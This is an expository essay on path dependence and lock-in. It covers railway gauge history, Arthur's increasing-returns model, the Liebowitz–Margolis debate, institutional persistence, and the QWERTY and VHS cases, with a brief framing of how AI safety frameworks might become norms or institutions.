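# Path dependence in technology, and how quickly the course of AI development can be changed

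## What does it mean to say that a technology's past constrains its future?

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists began using the idea in the 1980s to explain why firms and households keep using a technology long after the reasons for choosing it have gone, and political scientists later applied it to laws and public bodies. To explain a path-dependent outcome, we have to know what happened and when, because today's costs, tastes and engineering knowledge are compatible with several outcomes. One of the best-documented cases is railway gauge, the distance between the inside faces of the two rails.

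More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm). The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces it to the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, in the north of England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Those tramways had a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. Stephenson kept it, adding half an inch to give the wheels more play, when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 as the first line designed only for steam locomotives. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) found no sign that Stephenson had thought about which gauge would be best for the new kind of railway. Stephenson's son Robert told a parliamentary commission that his father had "adopted" the gauge already in use in his home region rather than proposed it.

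The Liverpool and Manchester Railway became the model for other lines. Railways that branched off it had to use the same gauge, Stephenson and his pupils took the gauge elsewhere in Britain and to the Continent, and some foreign engineers laid track to fit British locomotives. Three engineers from the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad visited England in 1829 and widened their planned gauge from 4 feet 6 inches to 4 feet 8.5 inches. Yet most engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, and in the late nineteenth century an important minority wanted a narrower one.

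### Contingent, persistent, inferior

People who cite railway gauge as a case of path dependence often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the outcome could easily have been different, that it lasted, and that a better option was available.

An outcome is contingent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone otherwise. The evidence for contingency in railway gauge is unusually good because the alternative is on record. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert concludes that the line would almost surely have had a different gauge if they had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade in another district. It is harder to know how far the rest of the world would have followed. Smaller accidents fixed the gauge of whole regions. The promoters of an early Ohio railway bought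 a locomotive that another buyer had cancelled, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit it. That gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, then spread over most of the state.

A contingent choice does not always last. The Netherlands began with a gauge of 1,945 mm and the German state of Baden with 1,600 mm, but both had switched to Stephenson's gauge by the mid-1850s. The contingent origin of Stephenson's gauge therefore does not explain why it has persisted, even though none of the original track or rolling stock is still in service. Puffert knows of no significant part of the world where gauge practice has become independent of its early history.

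The claim of inferiority is the weakest of the three. Most railway engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but according to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, they think it only slightly better and do not expect the gain to repay the cost of conversion. The claim also depends heavily on what counts as "available". Stephenson could have chosen a broader gauge with little extra effort, but a railway that wants one now must rebuild its lines and replace its trains. Puffert also declines to call the early choices wrong, given what engineers then knew. The larger loss came from having several gauges at once. In 1860, a train starting from an average point on the North American network could reach only 18 per cent of it before the gauge changed. By 1890, after a wave of conversions that included most of the South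 in 1886, the figure was 90 per cent.

### Why the gauge outlived the equipment

The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, named three conditions that can hold a technology in place. He drew them from the typewriter keyboard's layout, but the railways also meet all three.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. A railway that replaces worn-out wheels must buy ones that fit its track, and when the track wears out, it must lay track that fits its wheels. Railways almost never replace both at once, so the gauge persists even though no single piece of equipment lasts very long.

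A technology or rule has increasing returns to adoption when it is worth more to the next user the more others already use it. For example, a railway with the same track gauge as its neighbours can carry goods and passengers through without a change of train, so new lines nearly always took the gauge of the line they connected with, even where their engineers would have preferred another. The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how increasing returns can turn a small early lead into dominance.

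David's remaining condition is investment that is hard to undo, in skills as well as machines. For typewriters, the important investment was the typists' training. Durable equipment by itself keeps a technology in place only until the equipment wears out. Combined with interrelatedness and increasing returns, it produces a large switching cost, which is the cost of leaving an established technology, rule or institution, including the cost of coordinating with others. A railway that converts piece by piece cannot run its trains over the whole line until it finishes, and one that converts alone loses its connections to other railways.

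Lock-in is the state in which no single user gains by switching, even if all might gain by switching together. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, points out that a system may lock in to the best arrangement, to one of several equally good ones, or to one that everybody would rather have avoided. He adds that escaping lock-in requires an outside shock, such as a new technology or a change in regulation, that alters the users' incentives.

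How strongly these conditions constrain a technology depends on when people try to change its course. The Dutch converted their railways while the technology was still young, after Prussia showed interest in a common-gauge link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Spain exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe, so it had no such pressure until its network had grown large, and the estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has since deterred it from converting. A technology's malleability is how far people can still change its course on purpose, and how much money and effort that would take. Spain's railways became less malleable as the network grew, but engineers have recovered some malleability by using routine maintenance to lay concrete sleepers that can take either gauge, which will make a later conversion cheaper.

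### The next outcome and the long run

The claim that the past affects what happens next is much weaker than the claim that it affects where things end up. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2005) calls a process "outcome dependent" if the result in one period depends on earlier results, and "equilibrium dependent" if the long-run distribution of results depends on them.

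A simple random process shows how early events can constrain later ones. An urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back along with another of the same colour. If the first draw is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Early draws can change the shares a lot, while the thousandth changes either colour's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares eventually settle, but they can settle at any value, so one run may finish near 80 per cent maroon and another near 63.

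If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, history still affects the next draw, since drawing maroon makes brown more likely. But if the urn drifts to 60 per cent maroon, about six draws in ten will be maroon, and each of those adds a brown ball. Brown's share then rises from 40 per cent, and every run ends with equal numbers of each colour. Page suggests that the settlement of the American West may have worked this way, since where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, yet California might have become the most populous state even without the gold rush.

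A theorem about random processes makes the stronger claim hard to establish. If a process has a finite number of states, moves between them by fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, then it has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened early on. Anyone who thinks that an early event settled a technology's long-run fate has to say which of these assumptions fails. For the railways, the assumption of fixed rules probably fails. Each new mile of track raised the cost of conversion, so a change that the Dutch could make in the 1850s was harder for Spain more than a century later.

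Page uses the term "path dependent" more narrowly than most. In the same-colour urn, drawing three maroon balls and then a brown one leaves the same contents as drawing a brown ball and then three maroon ones, and each order has a probability of one in twenty. Because the order affects neither the contents nor the probability, Page calls the process "phat" dependent, an anagram of "path", instead of path dependent. David calls a random process path dependent if its long-run distribution evolves because of its own history, and the urn meets that definition. Page acknowledges that the urn is the model researchers on path dependence invoke most often.

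Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, even when this means only dependence in the long run. His example of long-run dependence without increasing returns is an urn that starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one; green and brown are paired in the same way. Whatever colour is drawn becomes less likely on the next draw, which is the reverse of increasing returns. But if red and maroon are counted as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is the same-colour urn again, with a long-run share that could be anything. Paired technologies or institutions that each make the other more likely can therefore produce long-run dependence without increasing returns.

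Increasing returns can also occur without path dependence. Another urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, and a brown draw adds a batch of brown balls that grows each period. Each colour has increasing returns, because drawing it makes it likelier to be drawn again, but brown's are so much stronger that its share always goes to 100 per cent. Page thinks the early car market worked this way and that petrol would beat steam and electricity in every rerun of history. He argues briefly for this judgement about fuels and engines and does not test it.

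So showing only that a technology became more useful as it spread does not show that a different start would have led to a different end. Railway gauge allows a better test because many regions chose their gauges more or less separately. North America ended up with one main gauge and Australia with three, and wherever a region settled on a common standard, it was one of the earliest gauges. But the regions also differed in traffic and politics, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of early choices. Puffert's study of North America therefore adds a computer simulation in which railways on a grid choose gauges in turn, based on their own preferences and their neighbours' gauges. The final map was quite sensitive to the preferences of a few early lines and to the order of construction, so in the simulation, at least, gauge meets even Page's narrower standard.

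### Junctures, norms, institutions and resets

In the economists' models, many small choices add up to a standard. Political scientists more often have to explain decisions that a few powerful people made in a short time. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* illustrates the difference with the side of the road people drive on. Drivers could in theory have drifted towards a common side by chance, but Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

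A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. In Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, people's choices during this period are much more likely to affect the outcome than choices made before or after it. The period has to be short relative to what follows, so a decade may be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. The researcher also has to name the institution in question, because a crisis that makes it possible to change a country's party system may leave its courts unaffected. Capoccia and Kelemen disagree with some earlier scholars who defined critical junctures as periods of change, because people may have a real chance to change an institution and end up restoring it. They argue that a researcher who leaves out such near misses will misjudge what causes change.

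Norms and institutions can both keep conduct from changing. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people maintain without legal force. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules, such as a regulator, a statute or a company's legal structure. When British engineers copied the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's gauge because their profession regarded it as best practice, they were following something close to a norm. For a brief period Parliament also wrote the gauge into the acts that authorised new railways, which gave it the backing of an institution.

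A reset is the deliberate replacement of an established technology, norm or institution with a different one. Decision time is how long people take to agree on a reset, implementation time is how long they take to put it into effect, and survival time is how long it then lasts. For example, Britain's Great Western Railway had a broad gauge of 7 feet. Breaks of gauge became a public issue in 1845, and Parliament investigated and restricted the spread of the broad gauge. The company began converting in 1868 and finished in 1892, so implementation took 24 years, and the result has survived for more than 130. Decision time was as much as 23 years if counted from the public dispute, and less if counted from when the company's managers first seriously considered conversion.

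Choosing a starting date is part of choosing a causal window, the stretch of time in which an explanation looks for causes and effects. Suppose a researcher asks why a new German railway line uses Stephenson's gauge. If she looks back ten years, she will find that engineers matched the adjoining track, and if she looks back two centuries, she will trace the gauge to the coal tramways. Both answers are true, but only the longer window shows that the gauge could have been different.

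Artificial intelligence has a far shorter record. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published rules on what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The rules may call for tighter security, limits on who can use the model, or holding back its release. The company can rewrite its own framework. If frontier developers expect one another to publish such rules and follow them, that expectation is a norm, while a law requiring them to do so is an institution. A company revises its framework when it adjusts a threshold, and resets it when it deliberately discards the old rules and adopts different ones.

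## How can a small early lead become hard to reverse?

Under increasing returns, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so the first few users can determine what everyone after them chooses. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows this happening in a model where users are rational and know what each of two technologies currently offers, and nobody owns or promotes either one.

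### Two technologies and two types of user

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, as steam, electricity and petrol competed to power the first cars. Each user keeps the old equipment until it breaks down, then immediately picks A or B and never switches. Half the users, labelled R, initially prefer A, and the other half, labelled S, initially prefer B. A user's payoff from a technology depends on her type and on how many people have already adopted it.

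Puffert gives a numerical version of the model. In the formulas below, *a* is the number of people who have already adopted A, and *b* is the number who have adopted B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S user | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, R users choose A and S users choose B. An S user chooses A only when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens once A leads by more than 20 users. If A has 80 users and B has 59, for example, she gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B. She chooses A, which increases its lead to 22 and gives the next S user a slightly stronger reason to do the same. R users already preferred A, so from this point everybody chooses A and the market has locked in. It would lock in to B in the same way if B led by more than 20.

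Arthur treats the order in which users arrive as a matter of chance. He imagines an observer who knows every payoff but not whose equipment will break down next, so the next user seems equally likely to be R or S. He calls these unknown timings "historical small events". They are too detailed for the observer's model to include, but they need not be truly random.

Until the market locks in, each adoption raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability. The contest ends when the lead reaches 21 in either direction, assuming that a user who would get the same payoff from both technologies follows her own preference. Because the lead follows a random walk, a market that starts level takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average to lock in. If A has a head start of 10, it is 31 steps from losing and 11 from winning, so its chance of winning is 31/42, or about 74 per cent. A lead of 10 is not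 unusual, since a gap of about that size between heads and tails is common after 100 tosses of a fair coin.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If each adopter added only 0.05 to the next user's payoff, people would follow their own preferences until the lead passed 40, and the average wait would rise to 1,681 adoptions. The equal split between the two types matters even more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the mathematics of the model, gives a formula for populations in which one type is more common. With 55 R users for every 45 S users, A's chance of winning from a level start is more than 98 per cent. Unless returns rise much more steeply than they do here, early luck can decide the outcome only where people's preferences are almost evenly balanced. Attributing a real technology's success to luck therefore requires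 some evidence about what its early users wanted.

### What increasing returns change

The same users behave differently if payoffs stay constant or fall as more people adopt. Under constant returns, they all follow their own preferences. Either technology can take a lead of any size, but the lead typically grows more slowly than the market. After 100 adoptions, a typical lead is about 10, a split of 55% to 45%. After 10,000, it is about 100, a split of 50.5% to 49.5%.

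Diminishing returns often arise when a technology uses up a scarce input. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good dam sites. If each adopter lowered the next user's payoff by 0.1, R users would switch to B once A was more than 20 adoptions ahead. Both types would then choose B until A's lead had shrunk to 20 again, so the lead could never exceed 21. After 10,000 adoptions, each technology would have half the market to within about a tenth of a percentage point, whatever order the users arrived in.

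Arthur finds four properties under increasing returns that are absent under diminishing returns, and two of them concern how the outcome is decided. The outcome is unpredictable, because an observer can forecast that one technology will take the whole market but not which one. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that small events do not average out as the market grows. If the same users chose in a different order, the other technology could end up with the monopoly.

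The outcome also becomes inflexible, meaning that a small change in payoffs no longer alters anyone's choice. The later the change comes, the larger it must be to have an effect. Suppose a government starts paying 1 to every new user who chooses B. If A leads by 25, an S user is only 0.5 better off with A, so the payment makes her choose B again. Either technology could then win, but B's chance is only one in seven. If A leads by 100, the S user is 8 better off with A, and the payment doesn't change her choice.

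Finally, the outcome may be inefficient, because people can end up with a technology that benefits them less than the one they rejected. The payoffs above are a poor test of this, since each technology suits half the users better.

All of these properties require payoffs to keep rising for long enough. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience run out, two technologies may share the market. Suppose that, with the payoffs above, each technology stopped improving after 15 adoptions. Its bonus would never exceed 1.5, too little to outweigh the 2 points by which each user prefers her favourite, so no one would switch however large the lead became.

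### How users can settle on the worse technology

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives another set of payoffs, in which all users are alike. The payoff from A is 10 + 0.1*a* and the payoff from B is 4 + 0.3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology. B starts out worse but improves three times as much with each adoption.

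Suppose two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. The first user would get a benefit of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The second user also chooses A, which now offers 10.1, while B still offers 4. After 100 people have chosen A, it offers the next user 20, and B, which no one has tried, still offers 4. If those 100 people had all chosen B, it would now offer 34. With 30 previous adoptions each, both technologies would offer 13, and beyond that B would offer more. The first 100 users get a total benefit of 1,495 from A and would have got 1,885 from B.

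In a small market, though, A is the better choice. B's early payoffs are so low that its running total does not pass A's until the 62nd user, so A would serve a market of only 50 people better. We have to know roughly how many people will end up using one or the other before we can call A the worse technology.

The users in this example are identical, so the order in which they choose makes no difference, and they choose A every time. People can therefore get locked in to a worse technology without any historical accident.

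### Paying the first users

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that somebody could make money by preventing this outcome. In their example, A and B are two places where firms might settle, and each firm's payoff rises as more firms move in nearby. A landowner at B can offer the first firms cheap leases, or even pay them to come, and recover the money through higher rents once the place has filled up. Someone with a patent on a technology can do the same by subsidising its first users. Since B creates more wealth than A in a large market, B's owner can afford to outbid A's.

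We can calculate what this would cost in Arthur's model, though the result doesn't estimate the cost of replacing any real technology. If no one uses A yet, the owner of B has to pay the first user 6, the difference between A's payoff of 10 and B's payoff of 4. The second user needs only 5.7, because B has gained a user, and the payments shrink by 0.3 with each new user until the 21st needs nothing. They add up to 63. If A already has 60 users when the owner of B begins, the first recruit gives up 16 to take 4, so she needs 12.

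| Users A already has | Payment to B's first user | Users who need a payment | Total subsidy | Users B needs for its owner to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 | 41 |
| 60 | 12 | 40 | 246 | 81 |
| 120 | 18 | 60 | 549 | 121 |

The cost of a reset rises quickly with delay, because the owner has to pay more users and pay each of them more. Doubling the initial gap roughly quadruples the total cost. An owner who starts when A has 120 users loses money unless at least 121 more people will need the technology, so launching B may no longer be profitable in a nearly full market. The break-even figures leave out interest and assume that the owner can charge later users everything they gain by choosing B.

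The totals in the table are also for a reset that leaves A's existing users with A. Moving them too would add the cost of their equipment and retraining.

Whether anyone would pay the subsidy depends on who owns the technology and what people know about its prospects. In Arthur's model, both technologies are open to all. A firm that paid the first 20 users of an open technology could not recover the money from later users, because a rival would supply them for less. Someone must also know that B will turn out better. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this, but they do not count it as a market failure if people choose A because no one could have known that B would be better. They reserve the label "third-degree" path dependence for errors that people could have avoided at the time. Puffert responds that the cases that interest him typically involve imperfect foresight, which is especially common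 with unproven products in untested markets. The subsidy reply is therefore strongest for a patented product whose prospects investors understand, and much weaker for an open technology in its early years.

The two sides also differ about expectations. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if users know that payoffs rise with adoption, everyone will want to wait for others to go first. Arthur avoids this by assuming that users' old equipment breaks down, which forces each of them to choose. Liebowitz and Margolis also consider a case in which all users end up with the same payoff, set by the final number of adopters. If everybody knows the payoffs and expects a large market, they argue, everybody will choose B. That is one possible equilibrium, but everybody choosing A is another, because a user who expects the rest to choose A does better by joining them than by being alone with B. Users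 who know the payoffs will settle on B only if they also expect one another to choose it. Arthur finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely.

Governments can subsidize a technology when no owner will. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance is on a "razor-edge", since a small subsidy fails to revive the one that has fallen behind and a large one drives out the leader. If a government has a clear favourite, he advises tilting the process towards it at the outset. Changing course is easiest then, but people also know least about which course to take, because the eventual returns to a technology are hard to judge so early.

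### From technologies to institutions

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that political institutions are more prone to lock-in than technologies are. One reason he gives is that private investors can rarely profit from subsidizing a better institution until it catches on. They cannot patent a system of courts or raise venture capital against the growth it will bring. He also objects that Liebowitz and Margolis take patents and capital markets for granted without explaining how a country comes to have these institutions.

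Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work on technology and finds them in institutions too: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Set-up costs are the simplest. Once a state has paid to staff an agency and establish its authority, keeping it is usually cheaper than building another.

*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David 1994) gives the most detailed account of how the other three work inside organisations. To explain learning, David draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that every organisation needs a code, a shared way of compressing and passing on information. Members cannot recover the effort of learning the code if the organisation abandons it. They also get better at handling information that fits the code and worse at handling the rest. Organisations founded at different times tend to have different codes, even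 when they compete in the same market.

David notes that machines wear out, while the codes and roles people follow at work become more ingrained with use. In Arthur's model, people choose between technologies when old equipment breaks down. An organisation's code may never break down, so its members can keep using it indefinitely without having to ask whether another would serve them better.

Coordination makes an institution hard to change because other rules depend on it. In one of David's examples, an organisation that recruits people by family or birthplace will find it awkward to promote them on merit. Its procedures for pay, training and dismissal come to depend on the recruitment rule, much as a railway's wheels must fit its track, so changing that rule disturbs all of them. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, describes a similar effect across whole countries.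 Firms and individuals invest in the skills that existing rules reward, so if the rules reward piracy, in North's example, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

Expectations can sustain an arrangement even when it has no other merit. Paul David uses the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of conventions, in which people who need to act alike but cannot confer repeat what they did last time, even if they first arrived at it by luck. Each repetition gives everyone more reason to expect that the others will do the same again.

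Courts that follow precedent formally tie later rulings to earlier ones, which gives people an incentive to influence the first ruling. A company that expects many similar lawsuits will spend heavily on defending the first, and David compares this with subsidising the early users of a technology to give it a head start. This also gives him a reason to doubt the claim, then popular among some legal scholars, that judge-made law tends towards efficient rules, because the party that spends most on the first case may simply be the one that expects to be sued most often.

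David's example of persistence is the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. It has 12 regional banks because national banks and clearing houses in the main financial centres influenced the law of 1913. The example shows where the structure came from, but not which of his mechanisms has kept it in place or whether anyone has lost much by keeping it.

Pierson adds power to the list. People who control a government can use its authority to increase their advantage over their opponents, for instance by changing the rules for the next election. This reinforces an early lead by a different mechanism from the one in Arthur's model, where a technology with increasing returns becomes more attractive to newcomers, including those who at first preferred its rival. An institution that rests on power may become no more useful to people outside the winning group, who put up with it because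 they cannot change it.

Pierson gives several more reasons to expect political change to be harder than technological change. Competition between institutions is weak, and the effects of a policy are often too unclear for people to learn from. Politicians have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that will come after they leave office. Many institutions also have rules designed to make change difficult. These are good reasons to expect lock-in to be common in politics, but the argument is theoretical. Finding out how common lock-in is would require counting the institutions that changed as well as those that lasted.

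### Objections to carrying the model into politics

Arthur's model describes users who arrive one at a time and choose for themselves. Most laws do not come about this way, because a legislature votes once and binds everyone, so the model's random walk and its figures of 441 adoptions and 74 per cent do not apply to them. The model fits better where many separate bodies choose in turn, as when the states of a federation copy one another's statutes. In other political cases, only the claim that leaving becomes harder with time carries over, and it needs its own evidence in each case.

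David himself warns against concluding that institutions are "just like technologies". Unlike the components of a machine, the people in an institution have wills of their own, and the institution has to coordinate them, partly by shaping how they think about their roles.

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen expanded on this difference in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (1999). She argued that the technological model treats the initial choice as too open and leaves too little room for later change. Some groups usually have more power than others before a political choice is made. The losers also stay in politics afterwards, unlike the makers of a failed typewriter, who might disappear. They may wait for better conditions or work within the institution for purposes its founders would have opposed.

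Thelen's later book *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) gives an example from German apprenticeship. An 1897 law strengthened the organisations of independent craftsmen, partly as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Over the next century, the training system that grew from it became central to cooperation between employers and unions. Its political purpose had nearly reversed, but someone who checked only whether the system had survived would miss this and call it lock-in.

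Herman Schwartz, also a political scientist, questions whether the mechanism is present at all. In his paper *Down the Wrong Path*, he argues that political institutions rarely meet the economic model's conditions of small accidental beginnings and steadily rising returns, and that scholars who invoke the model are often describing the exercise of power. On this view, Pierson's fifth mechanism explains most of the persistence, and the comparison with technology adds little. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* similarly argues that researchers have stretched the term and now diagnose path dependence in too many institutions.

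Either increasing returns or power can keep an institution in place for decades, so we cannot tell from its age alone which is responsible. Thelen argues that an institution is vulnerable to whatever disrupts the mechanism that sustains it. If people keep a rule because they have organised their work around it, reformers can offer to pay for the transition or arrange for everyone to move on the same day, as in the subsidy calculation. If a powerful group keeps the rule because it benefits, reformers will have to defeat that group or buy it off, and the cost of the transition for everyone else may hardly matter.

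## Do technologies really stay stuck with worse options?

Arthur showed in theory that users can settle on the worse of two technologies. Economists have argued about how often this happens in real markets since 1990, when Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. The argument has lasted partly because the two sides disagree about what counts as a mistake.

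### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off. For example, a man who parts his hair on the left on a whim may do so for the rest of his life. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can with what they know, but regret the choice when they later learn that another would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, people end up with a worse outcome even though a better one was achievable and someone knew, or could have known, about it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this avoidable error "remediable".

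They illustrate the distinction with VHS and Betamax, the rival video cassette formats of the 1970s. If the two were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree. If Betamax later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, it was second-degree. It was third-degree if most buyers preferred Betamax from the start but bought VHS because each wrongly thought the others wanted it. It was also third-degree if VHS owners stayed with VHS when they could all have gained by switching to Betamax together, even after paying to switch.

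Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and they wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a case of it in a market. Following the economist Oliver Williamson, they require a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of organising the change. Under this strict test, an outcome counts as efficient if users keep their current technology because getting them all to agree on a switch would cost too much.

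David replied that this definition nearly guarantees the conclusion. If everybody knows they would gain from switching even after paying all the costs, rational people will already have switched, so he expects such situations to be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He also objects to treating the cost of switching as unrelated to history. Suppose a better standard would be worth 100 million dollars more to its users than their current one, and switching would cost 150 million. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the users should stay, but if they had started with the better standard, they would have had the extra 100 million without spending the 150 million. David counts that as a loss due to history, even though trying to recover it now would be foolish. He gives the example of software that threatened to fail when the year 2000 arrived. Some of what firms spent on repairing it was the deferred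 cost of decisions programmers had made much earlier.

David adds that Liebowitz and Margolis leave out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need a government. A government might be able to correct an outcome that buyers and sellers cannot, though the correction might still cost more than it is worth.

Most disputed cases are second-degree path dependence, given Puffert's point about imperfect foresight. Kenneth Arrow, introducing Arthur's collected papers, had already said that Arthur's approach applies where people have limited information, and David had argued in 1987 that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis consider such cases commonplace, but Puffert finds them the most interesting because we can't predict their outcomes from costs and tastes alone.

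Puffert and David both add that people care about more than total wealth. If two formats are equally good, buyers may not mind which one wins, but the owners and employees of the competing firms will. The three degrees don't account for this, so a contest that makes one company rich and ruins another counts as first-degree, the harmless kind, as long as consumers do equally well either way.

So the dispute is partly about which question is worth answering. In any particular case, it is still a factual matter whether early events determined which technology won, and how much worse that technology was than a feasible alternative.

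### The keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter until its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, jammed less often. The resulting layout was close to QWERTY. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. David estimates that there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s, and by then rivals were building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars also began to offer QWERTY.

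David attributes this to how people learned to type. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers developed it on Remington's keyboard. Typists could take the skill to another employer, so few firms had reason to pay for training. Learners chose the keyboard that most offices had, and offices bought the one that most typists knew. By the 1890s, manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

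The QWERTY layout was deliberate. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculates that if Sholes had placed the letters at random, the chance of all seven letters of "typewriter" landing in the top row would have been about one in 5,000. This doesn't prove the popular story that he put them there to help salesmen, since nobody supposes that he placed the keys at random. Kay also concludes that QWERTY was about as good a solution to jamming as its designers could have found in 1873. If so, they chose sensibly for a machine that soon went out of use, which fits David's account well.

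The weak part of David's article is its evidence that a better keyboard was available. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932, which supposedly showed that the Navy would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) went back to the original trials and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a review sympathetic to them, Lewin (2001) lists the defects they found. Dvorak's 1936 book compared students of different ages and abilities from four unrelated experiments, without a control group. The Navy's 1944 study dropped some of the QWERTY typists' results in a way that could bias the comparison. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion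 studies and probably helped to run the study. In 1956, Earle Strong ran a more careful trial for the US government's General Services Administration and concluded that it would never recover the cost of retraining its typists.

Later research suggests that Dvorak's keyboard is better, but not by much. The three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage in typing speed at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced QWERTY typists on common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found a 4 per cent advantage. Such a small test of letter pairs is weak evidence about office work. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert that he estimated the advantage at about 10 per cent.

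Liebowitz and Margolis read the small figures as showing no clear advantage. Kay argues instead that in a competitive market even a 2 per cent edge should win unless something prevents it. The time needed for retraining helps explain how both can be partly right. Someone who types for four hours a day and becomes 4 per cent faster saves about nine minutes a day. If relearning takes 100 hours, an illustrative guess, she needs 650 working days, or nearly three years, to recover that time. If she types for one hour a day, she needs more than ten years. An experienced typist therefore has little reason to switch, while a beginner could get the gain with little extra effort, provided she could count on finding a Dvorak keyboard wherever she worked. Computers have since removed much of that obstacle. The Apple IIc of the 1980s already had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, though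 David rightly doubted that many people would use it.

Neither side has shown why QWERTY won in the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that rival manufacturers could have supplied training along with their machines, but, as Puffert notes, they give no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. They also make the plausible but indirect inference that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout because manufacturers competed fiercely. David shows that independent teachers favoured QWERTY, but gives less evidence that this decided the manufacturers' choice. We can't use trials of Dvorak's keyboard to judge whether buyers in 1895 made a mistake, because it did not exist until 1932. The relevant rival is the Ideal keyboard, which hardly features in the argument about speed.

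### Video recorders

Sony had almost the whole American market for home video recorders to itself for nearly two years after launching Betamax in 1975. Betamax still lost to VHS, which suggests that a small early lead is not enough to lock in a market.

According to Liebowitz and Margolis, Betamax lost to VHS because of the size of its cassette. Sony wanted a cassette no bigger than a paperback, which limited it to an hour of tape. JVC made the VHS cassette larger to fit two hours, enough for a film. Sony reached two hours by running the tape more slowly, and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, used the same method to reach four. The American company RCA, which had asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, began selling the four-hour version in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but within months VHS was ahead. By mid-1979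 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had 12 per cent of the world market.

There is little evidence for the popular belief that Betamax gave a better picture. In four comparisons in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, VHS came out ahead in two, Betamax in one, and one was a tie. VHS's larger cassette also allowed the tape to run faster for any given playing time, which improves the picture.

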